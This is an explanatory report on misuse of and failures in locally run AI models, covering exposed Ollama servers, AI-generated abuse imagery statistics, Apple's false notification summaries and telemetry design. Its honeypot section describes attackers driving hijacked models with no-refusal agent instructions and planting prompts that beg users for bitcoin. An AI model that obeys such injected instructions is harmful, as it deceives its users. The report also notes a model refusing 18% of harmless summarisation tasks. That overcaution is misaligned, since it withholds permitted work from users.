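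Scans also miss some exposed machines. More than a quarter of the Ollama installations Censys found were on ports (the numbers that direct traffic to a particular program) other than the usual 11434, so a scan of that port alone would miss them. The newer IPv6 internet has too many addresses to scan them all. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026), which covers mainly IPv6 routers and similar equipment, reports few exposed copies of Ollama but warns against concluding that they are rare on the computers behind that equipment.

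### What strangers do with an open model

Unlike scans, decoys can record incoming requests. Elzer and colleagues ran four decoys for 84 days in the summer of 2026, two with a cloud company and two on a university network. They logged 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses. Almost 80% of the interactions were only requests for information about the software and its models.

Most of the prompts were tests too. More than half of the 56,063 prompts were simple arithmetic, such as seven times eight, and others asked the model to repeat a number or spell a word backwards. Only 19 asked for something plainly harmful. However, the decoys had no model behind them. They sent prepared replies, and the better two could also do simple arithmetic, so a visitor with real work to do would soon have noticed and left. The low count is therefore not evidence that strangers rarely want harmful answers.

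Other decoys recorded the same kind of testing. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* describes 91,403 sessions between October 2025 and January 2026, of which 80,469 came from two addresses within eleven days. The most common prompt was "hi". GreyNoise believes a professional attacker was using these two addresses to compile a list of targets, but thinks another campaign in the same data was probably run by security researchers. Zenity Labs' *Scanning for AI* reports about 60,000 requests from 235 addresses between February and June 2026 that checked whether a server was working. Nine of the ten busiest addresses already had a bad reputation, but Zenity could not verify the senders' intent. Scanning companies also include some decoys in their counts of exposed machines.

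Some of the testing is commercial. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) reports 35,000 sessions in December 2025 and January 2026 on decoys run by the security company Pillar. Cohen and Fogel traced part of this activity to a marketplace that sells access to other people's models at 40 to 60% below the normal price. The marketplace's tests came two to eight hours after public scans on average, which suggests that the sellers either watch the published results or run their own scans. One of GreyNoise's two busy addresses is in a block that Cohen and Fogel link to this marketplace, so GreyNoise and Pillar may have been watching the same operation, and their totals should not be added together.

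Between March and May 2026, Zenity's decoys caught three operators trying to use exposed servers as the model behind an AI agent, according to Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent*. Two had connected programs for automated hacking, and the third had connected a coding agent with instructions not to refuse. One operator directed the agent at a real French auction site, but Zenity blocked the attempt.

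Zenity could read the target's name because these agents resend their full instructions with every request. The owner of a real exposed machine could also read them if they logged the requests. The auction site would have had less information. The agent runs on the attacker's side and uses the exposed machine only for its model, so the site's own records would normally not lead to the machine running Ollama.

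Strangers can also change which models are installed on an exposed machine. Elzer and colleagues recorded 3,832 requests to download models onto the decoys, from 45 addresses, and 501 of these were for models altered so that they no longer refuse. So when a scan finds an uncensored model on an exposed machine, someone other than the owner may have installed it. The decoys also received 29 attempts to create a model under the name of an official one, and 27 requests containing instructions to ask users for a bitcoin donation. If this worked on a real machine, its owner might well blame the model's developer for the strange behaviour.

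### Who can be told about an exposed machine

A scan gives researchers a machine's internet address but rarely its owner's name. They can usually look up which company runs the network and write to it. Shadowserver, a non-profit, does this routinely. Its *Network Reporting* offers network owners who subscribe free reports based partly on daily internet scans. LeakIX lets people look up their own address and set an alert, but this helps only those who already suspect a problem or like to check.

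Cloud companies are the easiest to work with because they know which customer rents a server, and they can shut it down or block its connections if the customer does not respond. Four of them, Amazon, Hetzner, OVH and Contabo, hosted about a third of the machines that LeakIX found, so contacting their abuse departments could help deal with many of the exposed machines.

If the machine is on a home connection, the researcher can write to the internet provider, which must work out which customer had the address at the time and pass the warning on. The warning may reach someone in the household who has never heard of Ollama. The provider cannot change settings on the customer's computer, and cutting off a family's internet is a drastic response to a hobby project. SentinelLABS notes that the controls available to large cloud companies often do not exist for homes or small rented servers.

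It is unclear how many of the machines are in homes. SentinelLABS places 56% of them on the networks of fixed-line telecoms companies, but a different grouping in the same study assigns 32% to telecoms and residential networks and another 32% to the largest cloud companies. Depending on the method, 16% or 19% had no classification. SentinelLABS calls this group anonymous, which is a little too strong, because a network can have an operator even if a database doesn't classify it. The missing information does make it harder to find out whom to contact.

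*Silent Brothers* discusses these difficulties but reports no attempt to notify the owners. Hou and colleagues did notify software developers or service operators when they considered it appropriate. Ollama's developers already knew about the missing password check and had decided against adding one, so a warning about machines already exposed is useful only if it reaches their owners.

An owner who is warned that their machine is exposed can shut strangers out within a minute by setting OLLAMA_HOST back to 127.0.0.1, and can delete any model they don't recognise. Learning what strangers used the machine for while it was exposed is much harder because, according to LeakIX, Ollama does not log requests by default.

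## How abuse imagery made with local image models was discovered

Someone who runs an image model at home can keep it closed to the network, so internet scans won't find it. But some people who use such models to make child sexual abuse imagery share it, and others can then see it. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British non-profit, runs a hotline where anyone can report such imagery. Its analysts also search for it and ask the companies hosting it to remove it. They saw their first AI-generated examples in spring 2023. The developers of open image models could not have warned them, and the early reports came mostly from members of the public.

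### What analysts found on one forum

By October 2023, the hotline had received roughly a hundred reports involving AI-generated content, but only 15 led to AI imagery that was criminal under UK law. The IWF also looked beyond these reports, which alone made the problem look tiny. Its *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023) describes a study of one forum where offenders talk to each other on the dark web, a part of the internet reached with special software that hides users' identities. Analysts identified all the AI-generated images that users had posted on the forum in September 2023.

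| Images | Number |
| --- | --- |
| AI-generated images posted in the month | 20,254 |
| Images the IWF selected as most likely to be criminal | 11,108 |
| Criminal images that looked like photographs | 2,562 |
| Criminal images that did not, such as drawings | 416 |

The analysts judged 2,978 images to be criminal, or 27% of those they assessed. The 9,146 images they did not assess either showed no children or were clearly not criminal, so 20,254 is not a count of abuse images. The twelve analysts spent a total of 87.5 hours on the assessment, or about 28 seconds per image.

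These results can't be scaled up to the rest of the internet. The forum's users had their own preferences, and a few regulars had posted large batches. The IWF also has no remit to look inside encrypted chats or file-sharing networks, which it leaves to the police. It did a similar study from 9 March to 7 April 2024, according to YJLC's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025). The IWF's *AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse a ‘stark vision of the future’* reports that analysts assessed more than 12,000 new images from a dark web forum and found 3,512 criminal ones. That is a slightly higher share than in 2023, but two months of forum posts are not enough to show a trend.

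### What offenders said about their tools

An image usually doesn't show which model produced it, so the IWF linked the images to open models through what offenders wrote to each other. Forum users who were asked how they made the images overwhelmingly named one open-source program, which they ran on their own computers. Some complained that online generators blocked their words or flagged their requests, and others wished for a version of a closed model that worked without the company's server. Users generally considered online services a serious risk to themselves. The IWF concluded that offenders could produce images "offline, with no opportunity for detection".

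I would not want to dismiss this evidence as gossip.

The users had little reason to mislead each other, and their complaints fit the IWF's finding that the best-known hosted services were blocking such requests effectively. Researchers at IPPPRI, a policing research institute, also studied dark web chats and found forum members teaching themselves to use AI for this purpose. But both studies drew on people who frequent such forums, who may be more cautious and technically skilled than other offenders. The posts show what users generally preferred, but they don't establish which model produced any particular image.

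The police could learn more from a seized computer, where the model file may still be on the disk, but they don't always need to. UK law treats a realistic generated image like a photograph, and a prosecutor does not have to prove that AI was involved. This makes offenders easier to convict but gives investigators less reason to identify the model.

### What the later counts include

The IWF's totals have grown since 2023, though the rate depends on what it counts. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives 491 reports with realistic AI-generated imagery in 2025, up from 193 in 2024. Over the same period, the number of images and videos rose by only 14%, to 8,029, according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The growth rates can differ because one report can lead to a single image or to thousands.

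In October 2026, the IWF announced that it had assessed 6,310 criminal AI-generated images in the first half of the year. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, compares this with 4,512 in all of 2025. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* gives a slightly different count for 2025, 4,586 still images, which made up about 1% of the criminal images that analysts dealt with that year. The 6,310 figure covers only still images, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026), so it is not comparable with the 2025 total of 8,029, which included 3,443 videos.

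None of these totals separates local models from hosted ones. The link to local models is strongest for the 2023 forum, but much of the later material came from elsewhere. The IWF's *Public exposure to ‘chilling’ AI child sexual abuse images and videos increases* covers 74 reports from April to September 2024. Of these, 73 concerned the open web, and members of the public made 78%. Some websites now offer image generators, and the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) describes single applications that require almost no expertise. People who once needed a model on their own computer may now use one of these instead.

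The totals also depend on analysts recognising that an image is artificial. They look for visible mistakes and consider what victims tell them, according to Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026). Often they can tell only because they know the victim from earlier photographs. A convincing image of a child whom nobody recognises could be counted as a photograph. Real images could also be mistaken for artificial ones. By 2023, police had met an offender who claimed that real images were AI-generated, and they disproved the claim by checking the UK's national database of abuse images.

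Sometimes the child in an image discovers it, and can report it without knowing what software produced it. Report Remove, a British service for young people, had received 420 reports of apparently faked or altered explicit images by October 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025.

### From the hotline to the police

When someone reports a webpage to the IWF, an analyst checks the images against UK law, finds out where the page is hosted and seeks its removal. The analyst also labels AI-generated images, which helps police trying to identify victims. To refer a child's case to the police, the IWF needs identifying information, such as a name or a school, which a wholly artificial image would normally lack.

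In the United States, reports go to the CyberTipline, a national clearing house run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). Companies must report suspected abuse material there once they become aware of it on their services. NCMEC's staff review the reports, make them available to the police and ask platforms to remove images. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* records more than 172,000 removal notices in 2025, with an average of 2.6 days until removal. It also shows that the system relies heavily on companies, which sent almost all of the year's 21.3 million reports, while the public sent about 170,000.

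A company that hosts an image generator can report an attempt to misuse it, along with the user's account. If the user runs the model on their own hardware, no company has anything to report until somebody uploads an image. The platform that receives the image may know who uploaded it, but has no record of how it was made. Neither the IWF nor NCMEC describes a step for informing the model's developer, who could not identify the user or remove the image.

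### Why lists of known images miss new ones

Platforms find much of the older abuse material by comparing hashes. A program calculates the hash of each uploaded image and checks it against a list of hashes of images that analysts have confirmed as abuse material. NCMEC's staff review an image at least three times before adding its hash to NCMEC's list. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies that had chosen to use them. The *Internet Watch Foundation Annual Report 2025* reports that the IWF added 317,101 hashes to its own list that year.

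Matching hashes against a list works well for images that people copy repeatedly. NCMEC knows of one child whose images have circulated for 20 years and have appeared more than 1.4 million times in the reports it receives. Some types of hash can match a copy even after someone has resized it. But a newly generated image is not a copy, so its hash will not be on the list, even if it shows a child whose earlier images are. Someone has to find the new image and confirm what it is before platforms can recognise copies of it.

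An offender can generate images faster than analysts can assess them, and many may never leave the offender's computer. Classifiers can help because they work from an image's content, so they can detect images that have not been identified before. The IWF considers even an imperfect classifier useful for deciding which images analysts or police should examine first. In *Threat of AI-generated content* (2023), it called for EU law to cover unknown as well as known imagery.

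### What NCMEC's AI figures count

NCMEC's reports involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. These numbers look like an explosion of generated imagery, but most of the 2025 reports concerned something else. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks them down as follows:

| What the 2025 reports concerned | Reports |
| --- | --- |
| Possible abuse material in training data, from Amazon AI Services | 1.1 million |
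| Abuse material in training data, from other companies | More than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse imagery | More than 7,000 |
| Users attempting to generate it | More than 30,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering an abuse file with AI, no text prompt included | More than 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as chat-based exploitation | More than 3,000 |
| AI involved in some way that the report did not make clear | More than 133,000 |

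Training data therefore accounts for about three quarters of the total. The clearest cases of generated imagery number just over 7,000. NCMEC also gives a broader count of more than 182,000 reports about people possessing, generating or trying to generate such imagery, which matches the sum of the three rows about users' images and files. Most of these come from the row about existing abuse files, whose description doesn't show how many led to a new image. The 133,000 unclear reports could include more cases.

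In July 2025, the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in half a year, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. Amazon had sent 380,000 of them. The public had no way to know what these reports contained until months later, when Bloomberg discovered that Amazon had been scanning its training data for known abuse images and that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, written soon afterwards in January 2026, explains this finding. NCMEC's form had one checkbox for generative AI, and companies ticked it for very different reasons.

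Some of Amazon's reports may not have concerned abuse material, because the company had set its scanner to accept loose matches and expected many false positives. The police could do little with the reports, which according to NCMEC contained neither the file nor its hash. Amazon told Engadget that its scans of training data could not provide as much detail as its consumer services (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*).

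The figures for 2024 are harder to interpret because NCMEC's page gives only the total. Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports of all kinds that year. If it ticked the AI box on most of them, they would make up nearly half of the 67,000. For 2026, NCMEC notes that Amazon's reports improved in the early months, but gives no total. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) still used 2025 data in November 2026. Its figure of more than 400,000 is roughly what remains of the 1.5 million without Amazon's reports.

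NCMEC's count of files is a better guide to generated imagery. From 2023 to 2025, its staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted files had marked only about 11,000. Evidently, companies often submit generated images without recognising them, or without marking them as generated.

Even this count can't show how much imagery comes from local models. Hosted services can report failed attempts, but an image made on a home computer is counted only if a platform or a member of the public comes across it and reports it. NCMEC's figures may therefore rise because companies that run hosted services are searching more thoroughly, even if local use hasn't changed.

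### Tracing the problem back to LAION-5B

In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a group that studied abuse of the internet, traced the problem to people who could act on the models. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) examined LAION-5B, a public collection of more than five billion links to web images, with accompanying text. Developers had used it to train Stable Diffusion, a widely used open-weight image model.

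Stanford researchers compared hashes of images in the LAION-5B dataset with those of known abuse images, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection helped with the review. They confirmed more than 1,000 images and reported their findings to law enforcement, according to DailyAI's *Stanford researchers identify illicit child imagery in the LAION dataset*. The true number is probably higher. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) notes that they had checked only part of the dataset, and hash matching could find only images that were already known.

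Outsiders could do this study because the non-profit LAION had published its collection. Nobody outside Amazon could have checked Amazon's training data this way. But after publishing the collection, LAION no longer controlled every copy. It withdrew the collection after the study and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full set of images would have abuse material unless they had taken extraordinary measures to avoid it.

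Cleaning the collection did not change the models already trained on it, so Thiel also wanted legitimate platforms to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion, Fortune (2023) reported. Runway, which had published that version on Hugging Face, removed it in August 2024, eight months after the study. Runway said it was retiring old research models, so the study may not have been the reason.

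The removal made the model harder for new users to find, but it had no effect on copies that people had already downloaded or on derivatives made from them. The same limit had applied earlier, when Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, filtered sexual images out of the training data for later versions. An offender quoted by the IWF complained that the filtering made those versions much harder to misuse, but it did not change the older ones.

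### Laws against the tools

In 2023, the images were illegal in the UK, but the models that offenders had adapted to produce them were not. The IWF was unsure whether anyone could demand that a model-sharing site remove such a model. In February 2025, the government introduced an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator designed for child sexual abuse in its Crime and Policing Bill. By October 2026, adapting or distributing such models was illegal and punishable by up to five years in prison, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026).

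Such a law gives hosting platforms a clear reason to remove these models. It can also let police act on a model they find on a seized computer even if they can't show which images it produced, though they still need another reason to seize the computer. EU lawmakers were still negotiating new rules in March 2026, when the IWF asked them, in *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026), to criminalise AI-generated abuse material in all its forms. In October, the IWF again urged the EU to act.

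Developers who tested whether a model could produce abuse imagery risked creating illegal images. In November 2025, the UK government announced an amendment to the same bill that would allow authorised developers and child-protection organisations to run such tests. Testing an open-weight model is most useful before release, because a later fix may not reach every copy.

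## What telemetry told Apple, vLLM and GPT4All

Apple can correct the language model on its phones after release, but first it has to learn that something is wrong. Makers of local AI software can learn of problems without reading everyone's prompts, either from telemetry, which the program sends automatically, or from users who choose to report a bad answer. Apple has both, but the errors that led it to suspend a feature became public through screenshots.

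### False headlines on the lock screen

Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on recent iPhones, iPads and Macs, can summarize several notifications from one app in a single line. As Willison (2024) understands it, Apple's own model, which has about 3 billion weights, writes these summaries on the device.

On 21 November 2024, a summary of New York Times notifications included the words "Netanyahu arrested". The newspaper had in fact reported that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. Ken Schwencke, a journalist at ProPublica, posted a screenshot on the social network Bluesky. Three weeks later, in the week the feature reached the UK, a summary of BBC notifications read "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, whom US prosecutors accused of murdering the head of a health insurance company, had not shot himself. According to BBC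 News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, the BBC contacted Apple to get the problem fixed.

The rest of the BBC summary, which covered Syria and South Korea, was accurate, so a reader who recognised those two stories had some reason to trust the third. A screenshot is also fairly weak evidence. The BBC couldn't independently verify the one Schwencke posted, and the New York Times declined to comment on it.

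More errors followed. ChannelNews' *Apple’s Controversial AI-Powered News Summaries Suspended* describes how the feature summarized BBC Sport notifications as "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay". Nadal is Spanish, and the story was about somebody else. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders called on Apple to remove the feature.

Apple first promised to make it clearer which notifications its AI had summarised. In January 2025 it suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps, starting with a test version of iOS 18.3. They remained available for other apps (MacRumors, *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News*, 2025). The test version also warned users that summaries might produce unexpected results (Engadget, *Apple pauses AI notification summaries of news alerts in latest iOS beta*).

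Apple had therefore learned of the errors, and it could correct them on every phone whose owner installed the update. It helped that the errors concerned famous people, that anyone could compare them with a published story, and that the publishers had reputations to protect. None of this applies when the model wrongly summarises a private message, because usually only the sender and the recipient know what the message said, and the sender never sees the summary.

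9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* reports that summaries for news apps returned with iOS 26 later in 2025. Users could now turn summaries on or off separately for news and entertainment apps, communication and social apps, and all other apps. The news option carried a red warning that "summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines", according to Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence News Summaries Are Back in the Fourth Beta Builds*. Without error rates from before and after the suspension, outsiders can't tell how much the summaries had improved and how much Apple was relying on the warning.

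### What Apple's analytics could have shown

Apple asks iPhone owners during set-up whether they want to share analytics. If they agree, the phone sends data about its hardware, operating system, performance and crashes, and about how they use its features. Apple says it either doesn't log personal data, removes it from reports before they leave the phone, or protects it with techniques such as differential privacy, which adds random noise.

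Such data is good for finding crashes, because the phone's software can detect that a program has stopped. But when the model falsely wrote that Mangione had shot himself, it had finished its task normally, so a usage record would presumably have shown one more summary, produced in the usual time.

To count false summaries, the phone would need some way to recognise them, and the model's own confidence seems to be a poor guide. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, gave factual questions to the Apple model that outside developers can use in their apps and had it rate its confidence from 0 to 100. The average rating was 98.8, and 68% of the answers were wrong despite a rating of at least 80. The ratings were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Google's Gemma-3-4B, an open-weight model of similar size, did almost as badly, so the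 problem isn't limited to Apple's model.

Pandey and colleagues found a better signal, which is how much a model's replies disagree when an app asks it the same question five times. On factual questions, withholding the answer when the replies disagreed too much raised the share of correct answers among those the app gave from 43% to 83%. But the app then answered only 28% of the questions, and running the model five times for each one uses more battery power and time. An app could presumably report the total number of disagreements without sending anyone's text. That total would still miss errors that the model repeats every time.

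### Two audits from outside

Outsiders can study a closed model on their own devices by giving it texts for which they already know what a good answer looks like. To test Apple's model this way, the non-profit AI Forensics wrote 200 fictitious news stories, made four versions of each that differed in the main character's ethnicity, and had the model summarise every version ten times. According to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*, the summaries mentioned ethnicity in 53% of cases for white characters, 64% for Black, 86% for Hispanic and 89% for Asian characters.

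No single user could have discovered this, because a summary that mentions a Hispanic man's ethnicity may be accurate, and the problem appears only in comparison with the same story about a white man. A reader could catch other errors by checking a single summary against the original. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) reports that, across 900 ambiguous social situations, the model invented a connection 15% of the time, usually along stereotypical lines. In one, the text didn't specify which of two clients had tested positive, and the summary attributed the result to the gay client. Gemma3-1B, a model a third of the size, invented connections in only 6% of cases.

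Pandey and colleagues also tested summarisation on 310 harmless texts, such as e-mails and news stories. The model refused to summarise 18% of them. Another language model rated 86% of its summaries as faithful to the source, the best result among the four small models they compared.

Both audits used Apple's developer interface. Pandey and colleagues point out that this interface doesn't offer the versions of the model that Apple has specialised for particular tasks, such as summarising. Neither set of figures is therefore the error rate of the summaries on people's lock screens. Both audits also predate iOS 27, which in September 2026 introduced what iClarified's *iOS 27 Release Notes* (2026) calls the next generation of Apple Intelligence.

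### What vLLM collects

When a program is open source, anyone can check exactly what it sends. vLLM is a runner that companies mostly use on powerful servers to answer many requests at once. Its developers collect usage statistics by default.

When vLLM starts, it creates a random identifier and sends it to the developers' server with a description of the machine. The example in vLLM's *Usage Stats Collection* includes the cloud provider, operating system, processor, memory, and the number and type of graphics cards. It also includes the software version, the model's architecture, whether the model is compressed, and about a dozen technical settings. The vLLM source code shows that a shorter message follows every ten minutes, with the identifier, the time and any extra measurements the developers have added. None of the listed fields is for prompts or answers.

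vLLM (2025) reports from this data that the time graphics cards spent running the software grew about tenfold in six months, and that more than 20% of installations used compressed models. The developers could also see which makes of graphics card and model architectures were popular, so they knew where faster code would help the most people.

The developers would learn very little about harm from this telemetry. Four hundred fraudulent e-mails about bank details would produce the same statistics as four hundred genuine ones. The architecture field records only a model's general design, such as "OPTForCausalLM". A modified version that no longer refuses harmful requests normally has the same design as the original, so the developers would receive the same value for both.

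The version number is more useful because it lets vLLM's developers estimate how many machines still run a version with a known vulnerability, and watch that number fall after they publish a fix. But the fields contain no name or email address, so the developers can't use them to warn owners who haven't updated.

### What GPT4All collects

GPT4All is Nomic AI's desktop program for chatting with local models. When users first start it, Nomic AI asks whether they want to share anonymous usage statistics and, separately, whether they want to share their chats. The window with these questions stays open until the user has answered both.

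GPT4All's usage statistics are more detailed than vLLM's in some respects. The change *improve mixpanel usage statistics* (Van Bortel, 2024) added the file name of each model that a user loads, any error while loading it, the number of messages in the chat and the time the model took to answer. A later change, *mixpanel* (Van Bortel, 2024), added more details about the operating system and processor. A file name can show that somebody has loaded a model labelled "uncensored" but not what they did with it, as was also the case with the exposed Ollama machines.

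The second question is whether to share conversations with the Datalake, Nomic's public collection. If a user agrees, the program sends each conversation there. The user can also mark an answer as good or bad, and suggest a better one. The terms warn users not to expect any privacy, because anyone can download the collection. Nomic AI's *GPT4All Datalake* explains that contributors can stay anonymous, or attach an identifier to receive public credit if Nomic releases a model trained on their data.

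| Data collection | What the program sends | Initial setting | How to refuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| vLLM usage statistics | Hardware, operating system, software version, model architecture, technical settings, a message every ten minutes | On | Set VLLM_NO_USAGE_STATS or DO_NOT_TRACK to 1, or create a file named do_not_track in vLLM's settings folder |
| GPT4All usage statistics | Hardware, operating system, model file name, loading errors, number of messages, response times | User must choose | Answer "No" |
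| GPT4All Datalake | Conversations, ratings, suggested better answers | Off | Answer "No" |

Of the three, only GPT4All's Datalake could show what a model got wrong. If a model recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, and the user marks the answer as bad and writes the correct dose, a researcher who downloads the collection can see the prompt, the faulty answer and the correction. But Nomic collects the conversations to train new models, and neither its terms nor its description of the Datalake mentions anyone searching them for harm or reporting cases to the model's developer.

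Few people with something serious to discuss are likely to agree to share their chats. Nomic AI's *Settings* (2025) lists sharing as off by default, and the company's advertising gives people a reason to leave it off. Nomic AI's *Run Large Language Models Locally* promises that "your chats are private and never leave your device", which is true unless the user joins the Datalake. A patient who chose the program for its privacy won't want to publish a question about a medicine. Sharing can also expose somebody who never agreed to it, for example if a user pastes in a colleague's e-mail.

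### What other local programs send

The best-known programs for running models at home collect less data than GPT4All's volunteers send. In 2025, Ollama's makers said they did not see prompts or answers when a model ran locally, though this did not cover the hosted models they had begun to offer. LM Studio's makers said chats and documents stayed on the user's computer. llama.cpp had no usage reporting of its own. These programs still use the internet to download models, and Ollama and LM Studio also check for updates, so a server's operator can tell that somebody is using a certain version.

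Developers whose programs collect usage statistics mostly want to know about performance and popularity. Text Generation Inference, Hugging Face's program for running models, sends a message when it starts, when it stops and every 15 minutes in between, but only if it runs inside a Docker container, a common way of packaging server software. Hugging Face's *Collection of Usage Statistics* lists understanding the causes of failures as one purpose. This presumably means technical failures, since these messages couldn't show that a model's answer was wrong.

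Jan, another desktop program, collects statistics only from users who agree. Its *Privacy Policy* excludes conversations and the names of the models people use. If a model began giving dangerous answers, Jan's developers couldn't use this data to estimate how many of their users had it.

### How a rare failure can disappear from the data

An invented example shows how much a program's maker would learn from telemetry that could recognise a harmful failure perfectly. The program has 1,000,000 installations, 2% of users agree to send reports, and the failure affects 1 installation in 10,000.

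About 100 installations are affected in total. The 2% who agreed make up a sample of 20,000, and 1 in 10,000 of those is 2, so the maker can expect two reports, though the actual number will vary by chance. Each installation in the sample has a 0.9999 probability of being unaffected, so the probability that all 20,000 are unaffected is 0.9999^20,000, or about 13.5%.

In roughly one case out of seven, the maker would receive no reports while about a hundred users had the problem. Even if the expected two reports arrived, somebody would have to notice them among 20,000 installations and decide they were worth investigating.

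This assumes that the people who send reports are typical of all users. If the failure mainly affects hospitals, and hospitals never agree to send anything, the maker will receive no reports of it, no matter how many other users volunteer.

### Adding noise to protect the volunteers

Some users would agree to take part only if their own answer revealed almost nothing about them. Randomised response, an old technique from survey research, offers this protection. In this version, each device reports whether the failure happened on it, giving the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer with probability 1/4.

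An affected device is three times as likely to answer "yes" as an unaffected one. Differential privacy limits that ratio. Under it, changing one person's data may change the probability of any result by at most a chosen factor, written e^ε. Here the factor is 3, so ε is about 1.1. A smaller ε means stronger protection and more noise.

The maker can't trust any single answer, but can estimate the total:

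1. If none of the 20,000 devices is affected, about a quarter of them will still answer "yes", which makes 5,000.
2. Each affected device raises the expected number of "yes" answers by one half, because its probability of answering "yes" is 3/4 instead of 1/4. Two affected devices raise the expected number to 5,001.
3. To estimate how many devices are affected, the maker therefore subtracts 5,000 from the number of "yes" answers and doubles the result.

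But the number of "yes" answers varies by far more than one. Each answer has a variance of 3/4 × 1/4, or 3/16. For 20,000 independent answers, the total variance is 3,750, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, about 61. Doubling the result in the third step also doubles its uncertainty, so the estimate has a standard error of about 122.

The true number is 2, but the estimate will usually fall between −240 and 250. The calculation can easily produce a negative estimate, even though the number of affected devices can't be negative. The failure would have to affect about 245 devices in the sample, or more than 1 in 100, to stand out clearly from the noise, which is over a hundred times the actual rate.

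Adding participants helps little. Even if all 1,000,000 installations took part, the standard error would be about 866 and the true number only 100. For a rate of 1 in 10,000 to be twice its standard error, about 300 million devices would have to take part. The Decoder puts the number of Apple devices with these summaries in the hundreds of millions, so Apple could conceivably reach that figure if enough owners agreed. Nomic reported a little over 250,000 monthly users for GPT4All.

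The same method works well for common behaviour. If 6,000 of the 20,000 devices use a certain feature, the standard error is still about 122, so the maker learns that the share is close to 30%. In April 2025, Apple explained how it uses noisy answers to find popular requests for Genmoji, a feature that draws emoji from a description. Apple polls participating devices on whether a particular phrase has appeared, and the devices add noise to their replies. Apple assures its users that this method cannot discover rare or unique requests, which means it would also miss a rare harmful request.

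Noise also makes it impossible to follow up. Of the roughly 5,001 devices that answer "yes" in the example, only one or two will have had the failure. Even if the maker knew whom to contact, almost everyone would reply that nothing had happened. The maker could ask every device again each week and average the answers, but each answer would reveal a little more about the person who gave it.

### Opt-in or opt-out

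Opt-out telemetry is on until the user refuses, and opt-in telemetry is off until the user agrees. In the example without noise, if reporting were opt-out and 90% of users left it on, the maker could expect 90 reports instead of two, and would be practically certain to receive at least one.

Programmers argued about this at length in February 2023, when Russ Cox, who then led the development of the Go programming language at Google, proposed adding telemetry to Go's tools and turning it on by default. The tools would count events such as the use of a particular feature, and Google would publish the results. Because Go had so many installations, each would need to report only occasionally. Cox argued that relying on volunteers would produce fewer reports, from a less representative group.

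Many Go users objected that a program should not send data without asking, even if the data was harmless. Some did not trust Google to keep the collection small, and others worried about European privacy law. Cox changed the proposal to opt-in within weeks. Go 1.23, released in August 2024, counts events on the user's computer by default but sends them to Google only if the user agrees.

Both sides had a point. Sample size was a weaker argument for Cox's purpose than it would be for detecting rare harms, because about 16,600 reports are enough to estimate the share of users with a common setting to within one percentage point, with 99% confidence. Reports from 2% of a million users would be enough if those users were typical, but they may well not be, and collecting more reports from the same kind of volunteer doesn't correct that. The objection about consent is stronger for AI programs than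 for programming tools, since many people choose a local model because they don't want it to send anything.

Makers of AI software differ on how to handle consent to telemetry. In *User Telemetry in TensorRT LLM*, an NVIDIA engineer writing as arysef proposed opt-out statistics for the company's runner, modelled on vLLM's. Osaurus, a Mac program for local models, keeps up to 64 events in memory while the user is undecided and sends them only if the user agrees. Requiring users to choose at first start, as GPT4All does, seems fairest because nobody is opted in or out merely through inattention, though the maker still receives data only from users who agree to share it.

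### People who do not want anyone to know

Neither default would catch the fraudster with the laptop. A user can switch off vLLM's statistics with one line of text or block the connection with a firewall. If vLLM can't reach the server, it keeps running without sending the report.

Making the reports compulsory would not help much with open-source software, because anyone can delete the code that sends them and share the result. People already do this for ordinary reasons. nm-vllm's *Environment Variables* shows that this modified version of vLLM has usage tracking permanently switched off. A criminal can use such a version or choose a runner that never had telemetry.

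Missing telemetry isn't a sign of misuse either. Hospitals and many other law-abiding users will switch reporting off too, and an investigator who looked for misuse this way would mostly find them.

Telemetry therefore works much better for accidents than for misuse. A user whose model mistakenly gives a dangerous answer usually wants the maker to fix it and may agree to send the details, but someone using a model for fraud doesn't want the maker to find out or intervene.

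### What local logs can add

Some programs keep chat histories on the user's disk. These contain what telemetry leaves out, so the user can look up a faulty answer without sending it to anyone. The law will also require some organisations to keep certain logs. vLLM writes a copy of its statistics to the user's disk, but these contain no prompts, so they would not help to reconstruct a harmful answer.

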